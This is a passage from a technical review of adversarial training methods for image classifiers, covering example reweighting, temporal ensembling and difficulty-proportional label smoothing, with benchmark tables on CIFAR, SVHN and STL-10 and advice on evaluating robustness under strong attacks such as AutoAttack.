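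$$\lambda_i=\lambda_{\min}+\frac{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}}{M-1}(\mathrm{rank}_i-1)$$

If 50,000 images get weights from 1 for the hardest to 10 for the easiest, the 5,000th hardest gets 1.9 and the 5,000th easiest gets 9.1. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this weighting gave TRADES higher robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, and higher clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was measured under a 20-step PGD attack.

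Ge and colleagues used stronger tests for single-step training, a low-compute form of adversarial training in which each attack takes one gradient step. For this training, they varied the step size instead of the loss weight. With GradAlign, a single-step method, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 75.96% to 76.50%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 38.41% to 40.58%. Using weaker attacks on hard images also prevented the sudden collapse to zero robustness that can occur in single-step training.

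### Temporal ensembling

An overconfident label on a hard picture can do harm even when the label is right, which is the explanation of robust overfitting in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. Its remedy, temporal ensembling, stores a running average $p_i$ of the network's predictions for each unaltered training picture and updates it after every epoch:

$$p_i\leftarrow0.9\,p_i+0.1\,f(x_i)$$

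The training loss on the attacked picture $x'_i$ then includes a penalty for departing from that average:

$$L(f(x'_i),y_i)+w\,\|f(x'_i)-\hat p_i\|^2$$

where $\hat p_i$ is $p_i$ rescaled to add up to one. The weight $w$ rises gradually to 30.

In a two-class problem, suppose the network's average past prediction for a hard picture gives the correct class a probability of 0.5. The ordinary loss alone would push the network towards a probability of 1, but at full penalty the total loss is lowest at about 0.52. The penalty hardly affects an easy picture, because its average is already close to 1. The network can still become more confident about the hard picture, but only as fast as the average rises.

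The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18.

| Dataset | PGD, peak | With ensembling, peak | PGD, final | With ensembling, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.74% | 50.59% | 41.84% | 49.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.72% | 26.30% | 19.34% | 25.34% |
| SVHN | 46.61% | 51.44% | 38.24% | 50.61% |

Temporal ensembling removes most of the decline in robust accuracy late in training. On CIFAR-10, it gains 7.8 points over PGD training at the end of the run, but only 2.9 over the early-stopped network, which is the fairer comparison. Clean accuracy at the peak falls by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100, and rises by 1.1 on SVHN.

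Dong, Xu and colleagues also tested co-teaching, in which two networks select low-loss images for each other and skip the rest. It peaked at 49.60% on CIFAR-10, one point below temporal ensembling, and they attribute the difference to the discarded training data. Smoothing every label equally reached 49.02% but still lost 4.6 points by the end of training.

The closest competing method to temporal ensembling combines distillation with averaging the network's weights during training. Its robust accuracy was slightly lower, at 50.42%, but its clean accuracy was 2.5 points higher.

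### Difficulty-proportional label smoothing

Lee and colleagues wanted an alternative to removal because the best number of pictures to remove changes with the dataset and the perturbation budget. Ordinary label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 1 to, say, 0.9, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the other classes. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing or DPLS, lowers the target further for harder pictures:

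1. Run ordinary adversarial training for the first 90 epochs, stopping short of the learning-rate drop at epoch 100.
2. Add up each picture's training errors over these epochs, measured without an attack, and rescale the totals so that the easiest picture has a difficulty $s_i=0$ and the hardest has $s_i=1$.
3. Replace each label with a smoothed one and continue adversarial training.

For $C$ classes, the smoothed label is

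$$\tilde y_{i,c}=\begin{cases}1-(1-\lambda)s_i & \text{for the correct class}\\[3pt] \dfrac{(1-\lambda)s_i}{C-1} & \text{for every other class}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is the target for the correct class of the hardest picture. Lee and colleagues used $\lambda=0.5$ on CIFAR-10. A picture with difficulty 0.6 then has a target of 0.7 for its own class and 0.033 for each of the other nine.

Softer targets reduce the pressure to memorise in the same way as the uncertain teachers in Lee and Chung's work. If the target for an image's class is 0.7, for example, training stops pushing the network's probability for that class higher once it reaches 0.7.

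Measuring difficulty for longer improves clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, measuring until epoch 90 gave 87.13% clean accuracy and 54.03% robust accuracy, compared with 84.13% and 53.34% when measurement stopped at epoch 10.

These are the results for PGD training at a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Clean, PGD | Clean, DPLS | Robust (PGD), PGD | Robust (PGD), DPLS | Robust (adaptive auto attack), PGD | Robust (adaptive auto attack), DPLS |
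|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.19% | 87.13% | 56.44% | 58.43% | 51.80% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.88% | 62.95% | 31.82% | 35.10% | 27.36% | 29.33% |
| SVHN | 92.96% | 92.94% | 52.88% | 76.53% | 35.20% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 66.95% | 66.16% | 36.49% | 38.27% | 33.12% | 34.75% |

Robust accuracy under the stronger attack rose on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 6.8 points. Clean accuracy fell noticeably only on STL-10. With TRADES, robustness rose by 1.1 to 2.9 points. DPLS also helped on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 2/255, where removing hard examples had lowered robust accuracy.

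The gain depends on which labels the method softens. Lee and colleagues compared DPLS with ordinary smoothing of nearly the same average strength, which reached only 51.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also left the labels unchanged and reduced the weight of hard images in proportion to their difficulty. This gave 53.20% robust accuracy, less than a point below DPLS, but clean accuracy fell to 86.10%. An image with a low weight still has a target of 1, so the network can continue to memorise it, though more slowly.

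Their theoretical argument for a proportional rule is weaker. It extends their model of robust and memorisation features to two classes with pictures of varying difficulty. Let $\alpha_i$ be the strength of the robust feature in picture $i$, $\gamma_i$ the strength of its memorisation feature, and $\lambda_i$ its target. The aim is to raise the weight on the robust feature relative to the weight on the memorisation feature, which means maximising

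$$\eta\sum_i(2\lambda_i-1)(\alpha_i-\gamma_i),\qquad 0.5\le\lambda_i\le1$$

Lee and colleagues conclude that the best $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $\alpha_i$. But each $\lambda_i$ enters this sum linearly, so the sum is largest when $\lambda_i$ is 1 if the robust feature is stronger than the memorisation feature, and 0.5 if it is weaker. These are the two ends of its range. With two classes, a target of 0.5 carries no information about the label. The calculation therefore supports a sharp cut-off, much like removing samples, and the evidence for proportional smoothing is experimental.

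The choice of difficulty measure affects clean and robust accuracy differently. With published consistency scores, which come from standard training, clean accuracy rose to 88.05% and robust accuracy to 52.90%. Using training error as the measure instead gave higher robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy. The consistency score comes closer to measuring atypicality, but one comparison isn't enough to show whether that explains the difference.

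In a longer, 200-epoch comparison on CIFAR-10, DPLS had the highest robust accuracy of four single methods, at 53.98%. Distillation with weight averaging followed at 53.49%, but had higher clean accuracy (88.28% against 86.17%). Adding weight averaging to DPLS raised its robust accuracy to 55.91% and its clean accuracy to 87.14%, which means much of the benefit of the two techniques is additive.

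### Gains that shrink under stronger attacks

Results for GAIRAT show that a PGD test can be badly misleading. Zhang and colleagues combined PGD training with three weighting schemes on CIFAR-10. MAIL, like GAIRAT, gives more weight to images near the boundary between classes, but it estimates how close they are from the predicted probabilities.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 100-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
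|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.07% | 55.72% | 52.51% |
| With GAIRAT | 86.20% | 57.46% | 41.39% |
| With MAIL | 84.98% | 57.51% | 47.29% |
| With memorisation weights | 87.03% | 57.73% | 53.92% |

Against PGD attacks, all three methods look about two points better than ordinary training and nearly equal to one another, but against AutoAttack, GAIRAT is 11 points worse than training without weighting.

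*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) first exposed the weakness with a small change to PGD. The attacker multiplies the network's output scores by a constant before computing the loss, which can restore a useful gradient. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), the robust accuracy of GAIRAT and MAIL tended to fall as this constant grew. The same paper notes that researchers had tended to design such methods to withstand PGD because AutoAttack was still new.

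The poor results have two compatible explanations. According to *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021), a picture that is safe from one attack may be vulnerable to another, so weights based on the training attack are misleading when the test attack differs. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) suggests that GAIRAT and MAIL leave too little weight on the less vulnerable pictures. Its weighting scheme beat GAIRAT by 9.6 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

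The second explanation agrees with the removal experiments, in which most of the robustness came from easy pictures. It would also explain why the memorisation weights, which favour typical attacked pictures, still work under AutoAttack. But in Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 comparison, GAIRAT was about as robust as PGD training under both attacks, so the size of its failure must depend on the dataset, the network or the implementation.

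Label smoothing can also inflate robustness scores measured with PGD. On SVHN, DPLS scored 76.53% under PGD but 42.01% under adaptive auto attack. Its gain over ordinary training was 23.7 points under PGD and 6.8 under the stronger attack. Lee and colleagues acknowledge an effect similar to gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer guides the attack usefully. They tried to reduce it by smoothing the labels only when updating the weights, not when computing the attack. With TRADES on SVHN, scores under the two attacks differed by only about ten points, and smoothing added 1.6 points under the stronger one.

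Even where there is no obvious masking, the ranking of methods can depend on the attack used. In the 200-epoch comparison on CIFAR-10, temporal ensembling scored slightly higher than DPLS under PGD (58.31% against 58.14%) but more than a point lower under adaptive auto attack (52.84% against 53.98%).

### Losses hidden by the average

Choosing a training method by overall accuracy can favour one that does worse on atypical samples. On CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues report that BAT with $\alpha=2$ has a clean accuracy 2.7 points higher than TRADES over the whole test set but 4.2 points lower on atypical samples.

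DPLS could also have lost accuracy on atypical pictures, even though its overall clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 0.06 points. If a tenth of the test pictures are atypical, a half-point rise on the rest would almost cancel a five-point fall on them. Lee and colleagues break robust accuracy down by class. It rose from 35.98% to 39.44% on the five harder classes and from 67.62% to 68.66% on the five easier ones, so easy classes do not account for all of the gain. But a hard class such as cats contains many typical pictures, and the improvement could have come entirely from those.

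Ge and colleagues tested several methods on the hardest 30% of CIFAR-10 test pictures. Clean accuracy on this group varied widely between methods, while robust accuracy stayed at around 15% for every method. They selected the group by how poorly networks classify the pictures under attack, which guarantees a low figure, but no method raised it much. As in Xu and colleagues' table, the methods differ mainly in how much clean accuracy they retain on difficult pictures.

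### What to measure and report

A designer who wants to show that a method limits only harmful memorisation should report at least the following.

- Clean and robust accuracy on typical and atypical test samples, separately. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have published memorisation and influence scores that make this cheap. By Feldman and Zhang's count, only about 900 CIFAR-100 test pictures depend strongly on a memorised training picture, so an accuracy of 35% on them has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Differences of two or three points need several training runs.
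- Training accuracy on atypical and mislabelled samples, separately. None of the methods here can reliably tell the two apart. Flipping a small, known share of the labels before training would show whether a method rejects wrong labels or simply rejects everything unusual.
- Robust accuracy under AutoAttack or something equally strong. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. A large gap between PGD and AutoAttack is a warning sign in itself.
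- Results of attacks tailored to the method. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which asks for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and a check that each has converged. For a weighting method, the tests should include rescaled output scores.
- Accuracy at both the peak and the end of training, with the peak chosen on separate validation pictures. All figures for a network should come from the same checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues instead report the highest robust accuracy that each method ever reached against each attack, so the figures in one row may belong to different versions of the network.
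- A control that applies the same treatment to other samples. Lee and colleagues' comparison with uniform smoothing is a good model. For BAT, the equivalent would be to give the same low weights to atypical samples chosen at random.
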